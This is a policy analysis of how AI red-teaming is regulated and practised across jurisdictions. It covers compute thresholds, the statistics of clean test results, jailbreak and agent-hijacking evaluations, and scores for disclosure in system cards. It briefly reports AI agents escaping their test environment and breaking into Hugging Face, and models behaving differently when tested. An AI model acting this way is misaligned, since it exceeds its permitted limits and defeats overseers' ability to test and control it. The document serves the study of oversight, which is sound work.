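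This would require fewer officials than testing every model directly, because the developer would pay for the testers. European authorities assign at least one test manager and one alternate to each bank test. With two officials per model, the roughly eighteen models above the EU threshold would require 36, the reported size of the AI Office's evaluation unit in July. The office would need fewer than that if each official oversaw several tests during the year, as they could.

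The scope of testing is harder to transfer to AI, because nobody can list everything people will do with a general-purpose model, whereas a bank can list its critical functions and an official can ask why card payments are missing. A regulator could start with the four risks that the Code requires every signatory to assess, but the same model may also give dangerous medical advice or help a stalker, so the regulator would have to decide which other risks to include.

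The goals are also less clear in AI testing. In a financial test, testers either gain the ability to send a fraudulent payment or they don't, but how much a model's answer would help someone make a biological weapon is a matter of degree, and experts may disagree about it. The financial approach works better for AI risks where testers can set a clear goal, such as cyberattacks or agents that try to leave their test environment. It is much harder to define a goal for harmful manipulation.

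Threat intelligence specialists would also have less evidence to draw on for AI than for banks. Banks have been attacked for decades, so specialists can study how particular criminal groups operate. In the European tests, at most one of the selected scenarios may be based on a future, possibly fictional threat. For AI, the most serious scenarios would often be hypothetical, so specialists would have to rely more on judgement than on records of past attacks.

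Secret tests would work best after a model's release, when testers could open ordinary customer accounts, try to misuse the model and see whether the developer's monitoring team noticed. Before release, there are no ordinary customers to hide among. The model may also behave differently if the prompts look like a test, and preventing that is harder than keeping a test secret from bank employees.

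The financial timetable is unworkable for AI because developers update their models too often. A bank's payment system will probably still be recognisable after a 14-month process, but a developer may have replaced its model several times by then. A regulator could approve the testers and most of the scenarios once, then have the team attack each new model. But a 12-week attack takes about 60 working days, three times the Code's example of an appropriate testing period. Requiring this for every small update would be excessive, so someone would have to decide which changes justify a full test.

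AI models are easier to test than banks in one respect, because testers can run thousands of attacks on a copy without risking customers' money. But the copy has to stay isolated, and OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment in July 2026. Rules modelled on those for bank testers could forbid attacks on systems outside the agreed scope and require a working kill switch before the first attack.

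## How the rules compare when applied to the same developers

No AI law gives a regulator the role that financial supervisors have in a bank's attack test. The AI instruments differ mainly in which developers they cover, how much they let those developers decide, and who sees the results. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes a side-by-side summary of the three state laws and the EU rules. The table below adds the other instruments. It omits Colorado's 2024 text, which the legislature has since amended, and the federal FRONTIER Act, which is still a bill.

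| Instrument | Legal force | Coverage threshold | Who tests | What the regulator receives | What the public sees | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Binding | Presumed above 10^25 FLOP, or by designation | Provider, with internal or external testers | Documentation on request | No test results required | European Commission | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
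| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary route to compliance | Signatories with systemic-risk models | Provider and external evaluators, with two exemptions | Model Report | Summary, if necessary | AI Office | None of its own |
| California SB 53 | Binding | 10^26 FLOP; main duties above $500 million revenue | Whoever the framework names | Internal-use summaries, incident reports | Framework, transparency report | Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
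| New York RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | As California | Whoever the framework names | As California, plus a disclosure statement | As California | State office, Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Binding from January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | As California | Whoever the framework names | As New York, plus a redacted audit report | As California, plus a redacted audit report | Auditor, Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million |
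| Texas AI act | Defence for companies that test | None | Company | Answers to the Attorney General's demands | Nothing | Attorney General, courts | No defence if testing misses the violation |
| US pre-release testing | Voluntary | Developers that agree | Federal testers | Access to the model | Nothing required | Federal testers | None |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Six signatories | Not specified | Not specified | Roadmap for controls | Auditor that the company hires | None |
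| Seoul Commitments | Voluntary | Twenty signatories | Company | Nothing required | Safety framework | Nobody | None |
| UK AISI testing | Voluntary before release | Developers that agree | AISI | Access to the model | Findings that AISI chooses to publish | AISI | None |
| UK Crime and Policing Act, section 111 | Permission to test, once regulations exist | Authorised testers | Authorised testers | Depends on the regulations | Nothing required | Government | Possible fine for breaking conditions |
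| Canada's voluntary code | Voluntary | Signatories | Staff or outsiders | Nothing | Capabilities and limitations | No public body | None |
| Canada's directive | Binds federal departments | Systems used in decisions about people | Department | Results stay within government | Peer review or summary | Peer reviewers, from the second impact level | None for AI companies |
| Australia's online safety standard | Binding | High-impact generative AI services, whatever their compute | Provider | Compliance report on demand | Nothing required | eSafety Commissioner | Up to A$49.5 million |
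| Australia's AI guidance | Voluntary | Any organisation | Organisation | Nothing | Nothing required | Nobody | None |

### Three developers

Suppose three independent companies each train one general-purpose model and sell it worldwide. Developer A's model has 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens. Its training compute is therefore about

6 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

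Developer A has annual revenue of $300 million. Developers B and C each use 2 × 10^26 FLOP, but B has revenue of $200 million and C has $2 billion.

All three exceed the European threshold. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act covers anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever their offices are. Each company must notify the European Commission, test its model adversarially, reduce the systemic risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A company that doesn't sign the code can defend using only its own staff as testers, and it needn't file a Model Report or publish a summary of its tests.

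A may be able to do less in two ways. It can argue that its model presents no systemic risk, because other developers use more than six times as much compute. If it signs the code, it can also skip external evaluators, provided its model is no more capable or risky than a well-documented open model that qualifies as a safe reference. B and C would find both routes harder, assuming their models are as capable as their compute suggests.

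The maximum European fine is largest, as a share of revenue, for the smallest company. Three per cent of revenue would be $9 million for A and $6 million for B. Both amounts are below €15 million, so the €15 million limit applies to both companies. That limit is more than 7% of B's revenue. C's limit is $60 million, or 3% of its revenue.

In the United States, A has no duties under the three state frontier laws, so it can release its model in California without a framework, a transparency report or any jailbreak testing. Consumer protection law still forbids it from lying to customers, and in Texas it would benefit from finding its own violations.

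B is a frontier developer under all three state laws, but not a large one. Under the New York State Senate text, B must publish only basic facts about its model before release. It must also report critical safety incidents and must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It doesn't have to write a framework, assess catastrophic risk or say whether outsiders tested the model. New York's penalty clause, like California's, applies only to large developers, so B faces no fine under that clause even if it ignores these basic duties.

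California's ban on retaliating against whistleblowers does have consequences for B. According to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), the ban covers all frontier developers, and an employee who sues successfully can recover legal fees. B therefore faces more legal risk under SB 53 for punishing a red teamer who complains than for having no red team.

C has the full set of state duties. It must publish and follow a framework, summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model, and send officials regular summaries of risks from internal use. From 2028, Illinois will also require it to pay for an annual audit. But C can lawfully write a framework that relies on benchmarks and includes no adversarial testing, then report that no outside evaluators took part.

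New York's wording may make a very vague framework harder to defend. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. METR reads this as a demand for more detailed frameworks. If C publishes one framework for the whole country, that framework will have to satisfy the New York wording from January. It would be risky for the framework to say only "appropriate testing, as determined by our safety staff", although a detailed description of a weak testing programme would still comply.

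The three companies' duties in the UK, Canada and Australia don't depend on compute or revenue, and neither do the voluntary federal arrangements in the United States. A, B and C can each refuse to give British or American government testers access before release, and can decline to sign Canada's code. The main mandatory rule is Australia's online safety standard. If one of the companies runs a service that people could use to produce child abuse images, for example, it must test for that risk and reduce it, however small the model.

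### Where the EU is stricter, and where it isn't

For frontier models, roughly speaking, only the EU regulates the quality of testing, US states regulate promises and publication, and the remaining countries rely on agreement. This summary needs some corrections.

The EU regulates the quality of adversarial testing more than any other jurisdiction does, but its detailed requirements are in a code that companies can decline to sign. Even companies that sign it choose which attacker their testers must match.

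The American laws also do more than regulate promises and publication. Illinois will require a yearly check of the promises, and Texas protects only companies whose tests find a violation. Outside the EU and the United States, Australia's standard makes testing mandatory without specifying how much effort is required, and Canada requires its own departments to arrange and publish reviews.

American state law also covers models that a company trains but never releases, which European law may miss. In New York, C becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model on which it intends to use more than 10^26 FLOP. Its framework must explain how it reviews risks before it uses a model "extensively internally". Illinois will also require regular summaries of internal-use assessments (Illinois Senate GOP, *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards*, 2026). Under the EU AI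 Act, the duties start when a company places a model on the market, although the Commission counts some internal use as placing it on the market.

A legal commentary in Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) calls this a structural gap in the European law. It criticizes the drafters for assuming a finished model, when the systems that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested. It predicts that legislators will eventually create a category of "quasi-provider" with duties during training. That would be sensible, since a model can do damage before anyone sells it. American rules have only partly closed the gap, because officials receive only confidential summaries.

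*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. The Commission has since opened a complaints tool for the public, another for businesses that build on the models, and a confidential channel for whistleblowers. The whistleblower channel will probably matter most for unreleased models, because customers can't complain about a model they have never used.

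### How many models exceed the thresholds

CSIS counted about eighteen models above 10^25 FLOP using data from Epoch AI, but Epoch's own list has 33, plus 22 that Epoch believes are below the threshold but can't rule out. Epoch gives no compute figure for eight of the 33 and infers that they qualify from their performance and their developers' resources. The list's newest entries date from about mid-2025, so the number in December 2026 is almost certainly higher.

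The two sources also differ on which models exceed 10^26. CSIS names xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Epoch's list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, below the American threshold, and gives a speculative figure of 1.5 × 10^26 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. When Epoch estimates compute from benchmark scores, its figures are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size could move either estimate across the threshold.

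Because of this uncertainty, sources disagree about who is covered. CSIS concludes that in practice California's main duties would apply only to xAI and OpenAI, while METR also lists Google and Anthropic. METR is probably right, because public lists lag behind releases. But outsiders can't confirm this, and an attorney general might need a company's own records to prove that the company had any duty under the law.

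Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. Its median projection for 2030 was more than 200. These projections exclude models that developers never announce, and they count a model and its fine-tuned versions as one.

In Epoch's median scenario, the compute of the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, if a legislature sets a threshold at the level of the largest run, the largest run about 18 months later would use ten times as much compute. The legislature then has to raise the threshold or accept that the law covers many models well behind the frontier. In the three states, the revenue test would increasingly decide which companies have serious duties.

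### What compute and revenue miss

If better algorithms let A's engineers match C's model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, A still has no duties under the state frontier laws. An earlier New York bill would have addressed one version of this problem by covering models "distilled" from larger ones, meaning trained to imitate them, if the computation cost at least $5 million. CSIS links this provision to concern about DeepSeek-R1, a cheap and capable Chinese model, and suggests that legislators dropped it because other techniques could also produce small, powerful models.

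A pending Michigan bill uses spending thresholds instead. It would cover models that cost more than $5 million in compute, if the developer spent more than $100 million on computation for its models over 12 months. This would include a company that runs hundreds of expensive experiments before a cheap final training run. But the price of computation falls, so the dollar amounts would also need updating. The European Commission's power to designate smaller models doesn't depend on a fixed figure, which makes it the best of the three approaches in principle.

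New York counts a developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further training by reward) towards its threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Suppose one company trains an open model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and another trains it further with 2 × 10^25. The finished model exceeds the threshold, but New York defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power to train a model, so each company could argue that it stayed below the threshold. In Europe, the first company is covered from the start, but the second has added too little to become a provider.

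None of the rules count the computation used to run a model after it is trained. A model can often solve harder problems if it generates more reasoning before it answers, or if its operator runs many attempts and keeps the best. Epoch declines to estimate the training compute of OpenAI's o1 and o3 from benchmark scores because this extra computation raises the scores. A developer could therefore make a model considerably more capable without moving closer to a legal threshold. The code's safety chapter, on the Future of Life Institute's site, partly addresses this, but only for models that are already covered. A signatory must update such a model's Model Report if a large increase in the computation used to run it undermines the signatory's reasons for considering it safe.

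The revenue test misses companies like B. On chips that perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, its training run takes about 139 million chip-hours. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $280 million, more than the company earns in a year. Investors can fund a run this size long before customer revenue could cover it, and the model could help someone design a weapon whether or not it makes money.

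New York originally used a compute-based test for large developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. In the version CSIS describes, a model had to exceed 10^26 FLOP and cost at least $100 million in compute, and B's model meets both thresholds. The amendment replaced this test with the revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

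The revenue test also takes effect late, because it counts only revenue from the previous calendar year. If B's revenue reaches $3 billion in 2027, B becomes a large developer in January 2028 and could release several models before then. The states count affiliates' revenue, so a large technology company can't avoid the test by placing its AI work in a subsidiary with no sales.

### Thresholds as a cheap first filter

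Defenders of compute thresholds can accept most of these criticisms, because they need only claim that compute, which a developer knows in advance, is an easy way to decide which developers deserve a closer look. A threshold also spares thousands of small companies from hiring lawyers to find out whether the law applies to them.

Epoch offers some evidence that training compute is good enough for this purpose. It estimated models' training compute from their benchmark scores alone, and the estimates differed from the known figures by an average factor of 2.2. That error is modest when the European and American thresholds are ten times apart. Compute can therefore sort models roughly by ability, though it does little to distinguish two models just on either side of a threshold. But Epoch compared only models of similar efficiency and left out reasoning models, whose scores depend heavily on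 the compute used to run them. The evidence is therefore weakest for the kinds of progress that critics worry about.

Revenue is harder to defend as a filter. It shows whether a company can afford an audit, and often reflects how widely people use its products, but it doesn't show what a new model can do. A legislator who wants to protect start-ups could reduce the paperwork for B, still require it to assess catastrophic risk, and penalise it for failing to do so. The European code similarly lets smaller signatories write less detailed Model Reports but doesn't exempt them from testing.

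A compute threshold used as a first filter needs a second stage to correct its mistakes. In the EU, a developer can contest the classification of a model above the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below it. California has neither procedure. If A trained an unusually dangerous model with less than 10^26 FLOP, California would have to pass another law before it could require A to publish a framework.

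## What a clean test result can and cannot show

A developer that has attacked its model 1,000 times without success can truthfully report "no serious findings". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a clean result doesn't mean the risks are low, because red teams with limited access or resources often miss flaws.

### The 3/n limit

Suppose each attempt has the same independent probability p of causing a serious failure. The probability that n attempts in a row cause none is

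(1 − p)^n.

By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest value they can't rule out satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 1,000 clean attempts, the upper limit is about 0.3%. At that rate, 10 million uses would produce 30,000 failures. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the test can't show that. For the six contractors who made 300 attempts, the limit is 1%, which would mean 100,000 failures over the same 10 million uses.

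*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how often an unsafe model would pass a test. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts has a 59% chance of completing a 520-prompt benchmark without a failure. The benchmark would need 2,995 prompts to bring that chance below 5%. For a model that fails once in 100,000 prompts, the benchmark would need about 300,000.

Kaur also argues against dismissing clean results altogether, because they are strong evidence about common failures. If a model's failure rate is either 1% or 0.5%, a clean run of 520 prompts multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by about 14. If the two candidate rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same run multiplies those odds by only 1.3. A clean result on a benchmark of ordinary size is therefore good evidence about everyday rudeness but very weak evidence about a rare failure that helps someone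 build a weapon.

### Similar prompts and skilled attackers

The formula assumes independent attempts, but testers often write one prompt and then produce variations on it. If the model refuses the original, it will probably refuse most of the variations too. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ measures how strongly their results go together. Suppose the 1,000 prompts are 40 families of 25, with ρ = 0.1. They are then worth about

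1,000 / (1 + 24 × 0.1) ≈ 294

independent prompts, and the upper limit rises from 0.3% to about 1%. If all the prompts in a family always succeed or fail together, the 1,000 prompts are worth only 40, and the limit is about 7%. The correction is approximate, but ignoring the similarity always makes the test look more informative than it was.

Repeating the same attack raises a similar problem. In CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, testers tried to make an AI agent carry out five harmful tasks. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average. When the testers tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%. With an independent 57% chance of success on each try, an attack would almost never fail 25 times in a row, so some attacks must have kept failing while others needed only a few more tries.

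A human red teamer usually adjusts each prompt to the model's last answer. Kaur counts such a campaign as a single trial, even if it contains a hundred prompts. With n = 1, the formula gives an upper limit of 95% on the chance that the next campaign would succeed, so one clean campaign rules out almost nothing. Five clean campaigns lower the limit to 45%, provided they are independent. They may not be if the same kind of people are hired each time. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) points out that repetition doesn't necessarily widen coverage if the team is assembled the same way.

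One skilled human red-teaming campaign may be far more likely to find a flaw than a benchmark of 1,000 fixed prompts. But its value depends on the team's ability, which the number of prompts doesn't measure.

Real attackers don't choose prompts at random either. If only one in ten million of the prompts that testers might write triggers a flaw, a test of 1,000 random prompts has a 0.01% chance of finding it. An attacker who has found the right wording can use it every time and share it with others. The 0.3% limit applies only to prompts like those in the test, so it doesn't show how often a determined attacker would succeed.

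### What a regulator can infer

A regulator usually wants to learn from a clean report whether the model has a serious flaw and whether the developer tested it properly. Suppose half of all models have a serious flaw, and half of all tests are thorough while the other half are token tests. A thorough test finds a serious flaw 80% of the time, a token test finds it 10% of the time, and neither reports a flaw that isn't there. The expected results for 200 models are as follows.

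| | 100 thorough tests | 100 token tests |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed models, flaw found | 40 | 5 |
| Flawed models, flaw missed | 10 | 45 |
| Models without a serious flaw | 50 | 50 |
| Clean reports | 60 | 95 |

If a thorough test comes back clean, the chance that the model is flawed is 10/60, or 17%. If a token test comes back clean, the chance is 45/95, or 47%, only slightly below the 50% the regulator started with. A regulator who can't tell which test was run has to pool the two columns, which gives 55/155, or 35%.

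The clean report also makes it less likely that this test was thorough. Of the 155 clean reports, 60 come from thorough tests, so the chance falls from 50% to 39%. Token tests produce more of the clean reports because they rarely find anything.

The results depend on the assumptions. Each row below changes one of them and leaves the rest as they were.

| Assumption | Chance of a flaw after a clean thorough test | Chance of a flaw after a clean token test | Chance that a clean test was thorough |
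|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 17% | 47% | 39% |
| 10% of models are flawed | 2% | 9% | 48% |
| 90% of models are flawed | 64% | 89% | 24% |
| Thorough tests find 50% of flaws | 33% | 47% | 44% |
| Thorough tests find 95% of flaws | 5% | 47% | 36% |
| Token tests find 40% of flaws | 17% | 38% | 43% |

The effect of a clean report also depends on how common the regulator thinks thorough tests are. If it assumes that 80% are thorough, a clean report lowers the probability that a particular test was thorough only to 72%. A clean report lowers this probability in every row, whether slightly or greatly, and will do so whenever some models are flawed and thorough tests find more flaws than token ones.

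The 90% row may be too optimistic for some flaws. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that its red team broke every system it tested. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 frontier models. Every model failed at least once. If all models have the flaw being tested for, every clean report has missed it, and only 20 of the 110 clean reports (18%) would come from thorough tests. It would then be more useful to ask how much effort an attack takes than whether one exists.

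### How much effort changes the result

The 80% and 10% detection rates are invented, and a clean report doesn't contain the real ones. Recent experiments suggest that the gap between good and poor testing can be very large.

Skill made the biggest difference in CAISI's agent tests, which used an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and British red teamers then used some of the tasks to develop new attacks for this model, the best of which succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had held back. A developer that had run only the existing attacks would have reported a fairly secure agent.

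In the competition, attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on weaker ones too, but attacks on weaker models transferred poorly to more robust ones. A developer could therefore test a robust model with a large collection of attacks that once broke weaker models and get an almost clean result. AIS's *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tried automated attacks on 7,826 harmful requests and found that most of the remaining failures came from attacks that adapted to the model's answers. Disguising a request in a fixed way almost never worked.

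Whether testers find a failure also depends on how long they look. In AISI's tests of safeguards against biological misuse, finding a universal jailbreak took 10 minutes of expert work for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. AISI often found safeguards on other subjects much easier to get around. A model can therefore look robust in its developer's safety report, according to a speaker in *State of Jailbreaks*, and then users quickly post failures on less protected subjects.

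Testers can make a clean result more informative by stating the range of attacker costs it covers. FAR.AI, a research organisation, tested four leading models for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) and found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated attacker cost of $14,000. This does not show whether an attacker with $50,000 would succeed, but readers know where the search stopped.

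The results of tests for dangerous abilities, unlike tests of safeguards, depend heavily on how much computation the model may use. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models on five sets of difficult tasks, with ten runs per task. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved scores on advanced mathematics by 12 percentage points on average, though the gain varied greatly between models. On a broad set of expert questions, raising it from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added about 12 points.

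More computation doesn't always help. Raising the token limit several hundredfold on health questions added only 0.3 points, as did nearly doubling an already large limit on software tasks. But letting models revise their answers to the health questions and counting the best one raised the share of runs above a set score by 14 points. A tester who changed only the token limit would have wrongly concluded that extra effort was pointless.

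Hacking tests show a clearer trend, with models doing better as their token budget grows. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, about 8% of tasks were solved only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens. AISI also estimated that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of task the best models could complete with 80% reliability from about 2 hours of human work to 14. According to AISI, each doubling of the budget adds roughly the same number of points, so testers have no obvious place to stop. Two weeks of work on a model's tools and instructions also raised its score on AISI's hacking tasks by nearly 10 points. The EU's Code of Practice calls for testers to match a misuser's elicitation, and these results show that elicitation measurably changes scores.

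Even the wording of the testers' instructions affects the results. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports 22,500 attacks on five models by an AI attacker, using 45 sets of instructions adapted from five real exercises. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included worked examples, and 14.4% when they didn't. They succeeded 15.1% of the time when the instructions defined harm explicitly, and 18.7% when they didn't. Neither comparison is conclusive, because the original exercises also differed in other ways. The choice of which risk to test for mattered nearly as much as the choice of model, so a developer can influence its results before testing begins.

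A test can produce a clean result even when some attacks succeeded, because of how the attempts are scored. *Agentic Security* (2026) reports that many testing tools record an attack as failed whenever the scorer can't evaluate it, such as after an error or a partly compliant answer. Suppose 10 of 1,000 attacks succeed but the scorer can't read those 10 answers. Such a tool would report 1,000 failed attacks. This makes a model look safer when successful attacks are harder to score than unsuccessful ones, and *Agentic Security* finds that the bias is concentrated in the most severe cases.

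Loose scoring can overstate how often attacks succeed. In one test in *GreyZone* (2026), a banking assistant selected an unauthorised payee and asked the user to confirm the payment. A lenient scorer might count that as a successful attack, but *GreyZone* required a completed transaction. A regulator can't compare two developers' attack success rates without knowing how each scored its tests, even if both rates are zero.

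Models may also behave differently when they are being tested, which weakens any clean result.

### Findings and repairs as evidence

Developers can reply that red teaming is meant to find and fix flaws, not to certify that none exist. Majumdar and colleagues describe it as a collaborative search for what could lead to failure in real use. On this view, a regulator should focus more on what the testers found and what the developer did about it.

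In the example of 200 models, 40 of the 45 tests that find a flaw are thorough, so a serious finding raises the chance that a test was thorough from 50% to 89%. A finding is also easier to check than a clean result. An outside expert can rerun the attack on the old version to confirm that the flaw was real, then run it on the new version to see whether the repair works.

Two cases from 2026 show why the second check matters. AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for harmful hacking requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying the final version. In FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026), a publicly known jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Anyone with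 access to the model could have found in minutes that the developer had not fixed it.

If regulators rewarded findings, though, developers could easily produce more of them. The simplest way is to count one flaw many times, such as by listing 30 versions of the same prompt as 30 findings. Software can already do most of the paperwork. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a platform that automatically turns attacks into findings with severity ratings, evidence and references to compliance standards. This helps honest teams, but it also means that a long, well-formatted list takes little effort to produce.

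Some findings may not be flaws. *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026) used an automated search to attack agents built on a small OpenAI model. One version of the search produced 18 findings and no verified attacks, while another produced 13 findings and one verified attack. A regulator who ranked the two versions by number of findings would have preferred the one with no verified attacks.

A developer could also choose an easy target. It might test an early version before adding the safeguards it had always planned, find 40 serious flaws, add the safeguards and report 40 repairs. Or its engineers could leave a known flaw in place for the red team to discover. Repairs can also be superficial, if the developer blocks the exact wording of a successful attack but leaves the underlying weakness. Rerunning the original prompt would then make the repair look successful, so the person checking it has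 to try variations of the prompt.

Rewarding findings would also be unfair to developers of safe models. If only 10% of models have a serious flaw, a thorough test that catches 80% of these flaws will come back clean 92% of the time. A rule that treated a lack of findings as proof of poor testing would punish most careful developers and encourage them to exaggerate minor problems.

A regulator can reduce these problems by ignoring the total number of findings and examining a few of the most serious ones. It can check whether each flaw was in the version the developer meant to release, how much work it took to find, and whether an outsider could still exploit a variation after the repair. This would show that the team could find at least some difficult flaws, but not how many others it missed. Estimating that number takes separate methods.

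## What the record shows about testing and disclosure in practice

Most of what outsiders know about red teaming in practice comes from documents the developers wrote. The main one is the system card, a report that a developer publishes with a new model to describe its abilities, tests and safeguards. Several groups score these documents. The scores are a useful check on disclosure, but a company gets no credit for a careful test it did not disclose and may get some for a poor test it described well.

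### How the published reports score

The broadest scoring is the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff gathered evidence on nine developers up to 3 June 2026 from system cards, research papers, news reports and a 35-question survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six domains, each deciding how much weight to give each piece of evidence.

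In risk assessment, the domain that covers testing, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-. The other four (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai) each got an F, mostly because they had published so little for the experts to assess.

More AI companies now disclose their elicitation methods, meaning how they draw out their models' abilities during testing. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that three of eight companies did so. By June 2026 five of nine did, although xAI reported only that it had tested versions of its models without safeguards.

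The worst result was for independent review, in which outside experts check the developer's own tests and its interpretation of the results. The institute's staff found no mention of it for any of the nine models. Several companies do arrange external testing, but this doesn't replace independent review. An outside team that attacks a model's hacking safeguards, for example, doesn't learn whether the developer's biology tests were any good. The institute also found that no company had run a human uplift trial on the model the institute assessed. In such a trial, researchers compare how well people perform a dangerous task with and without the model's help. Anthropic had run such trials on Claude Opus 4.6, the version before the one assessed.

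The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. The overall scores in its AI Safety Index are also a poor guide to red teaming, because they include matters such as whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence. Anthropic led with 2.64 points in the *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) and with 2.66 a year later, on a scale where an A+ is worth 4.3. The difference means little because the institute changed some indicators in between.

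Academic scores have similar limits. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) describes software that searches public documents for evidence on 23 subjects, including jailbreak tests. The software can cover many models quickly, but it finds only what companies publish. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores companies' promises instead of their tests. One developer scores 10% on letting third parties repeat its safeguard tests, because it promised internal testing "supplemented by external experts" without describing their methods or expertise. It scores 25% on sharing results, because its model cards cover only public benchmarks. Under California's SB 53, a company could easily keep promises like these.

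### Who tests from outside, and on what terms

System cards often mention external testers without describing their working conditions. The Future of Life Institute's late 2025 AI Safety Index gives more detail because it combines published reports with companies' survey answers.

| | Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | OpenAI, GPT-5 | Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | xAI, Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers named | Two | Nine | None | None |
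| Longest access reported | Not given | Over two weeks, at most three | Over three weeks, at most five | Over five weeks |
| Least restricted version offered | Pre-release snapshot | No filters or refusal training | No filters | No filters or refusal training |
| Testers' right to publish | After company review | Free for tests of the released model, otherwise after review | Google's staff write up the results | After company review |

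Z.ai named a research academy under China's industry ministry as its tester. The institute found no mention of external testing for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

OpenAI's longest testing period was shorter than the EU code's example of 20 business days, Google's may have been long enough, and xAI's clearly was. But because xAI didn't name its testers, outsiders can't ask them how they used their five weeks with an unrestricted model. In the 2026 edition, one of the experts found "gaping holes" in xAI's assessment of its next model. An outsider can't tell whether xAI's testers had plenty of time and used it badly or the survey answer was too generous.

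Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, surveyed third-party assessment as it stood in January 2026, drawing on published work and their own experience. They found that outside testers mostly get the same kind of access as the public. Testing rarely lasts more than a few weeks and often lasts only days. Testers have a fraction of the developer's staff and computing power, and rarely if ever receive the training data or see the model's internals.

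Testers also run into practical problems. Some developers allow so few requests per minute that a large test can't finish. Software bugs can appear after hours of work, and a developer may update the model halfway through, which invalidates the earlier results. Some providers substitute a weaker model without notice when their servers are busy. A tester might then report on a different model from the one the developer plans to release, and would have little way to find out.

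Developers take part in testing voluntarily and negotiate confidential contracts, so regulators and the public rarely see who chose a test's scope or who may publish its results. Like AISI, private testers need the developer's goodwill to see its next model. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide specialise in this work, including perhaps 21 to 50 at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. This shortage makes the code's exemption for developers that can't find a qualified evaluator more reasonable, but also easier to abuse.

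Several people who wrote the survey work for organisations that would get more business if auditing spread, so they have an interest in describing current practice as inadequate. But they know the working conditions first-hand, and the companies' own survey answers support their account of how short the testing periods are.

In one example of better practice, METR read the unredacted version of a developer's safety document and could then state publicly whether the redactions were reasonable, without revealing the redacted material.

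### Three releases from 2026

The Future of Life Institute's grading sheets summarise the system cards for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most recent models it assessed from the three leading companies. All three companies have since released newer models.

| | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| People testing for biological and chemical risks | Eleven experts | SecureBio and CAISI, plus a public bug bounty | Outside testers, not named |
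| Outside hacking tests | UK AISI | Irregular, CAISI and UK AISI | Outside testers, not named |
| Versions tested | Several, including some without refusal training | Several, including some that refuse less | The model with and without its extended reasoning mode |
| Biology finding | Strong on published research, weak on new approaches | "High" capability, below "Critical" | Accurate answers, but below Google's threshold |
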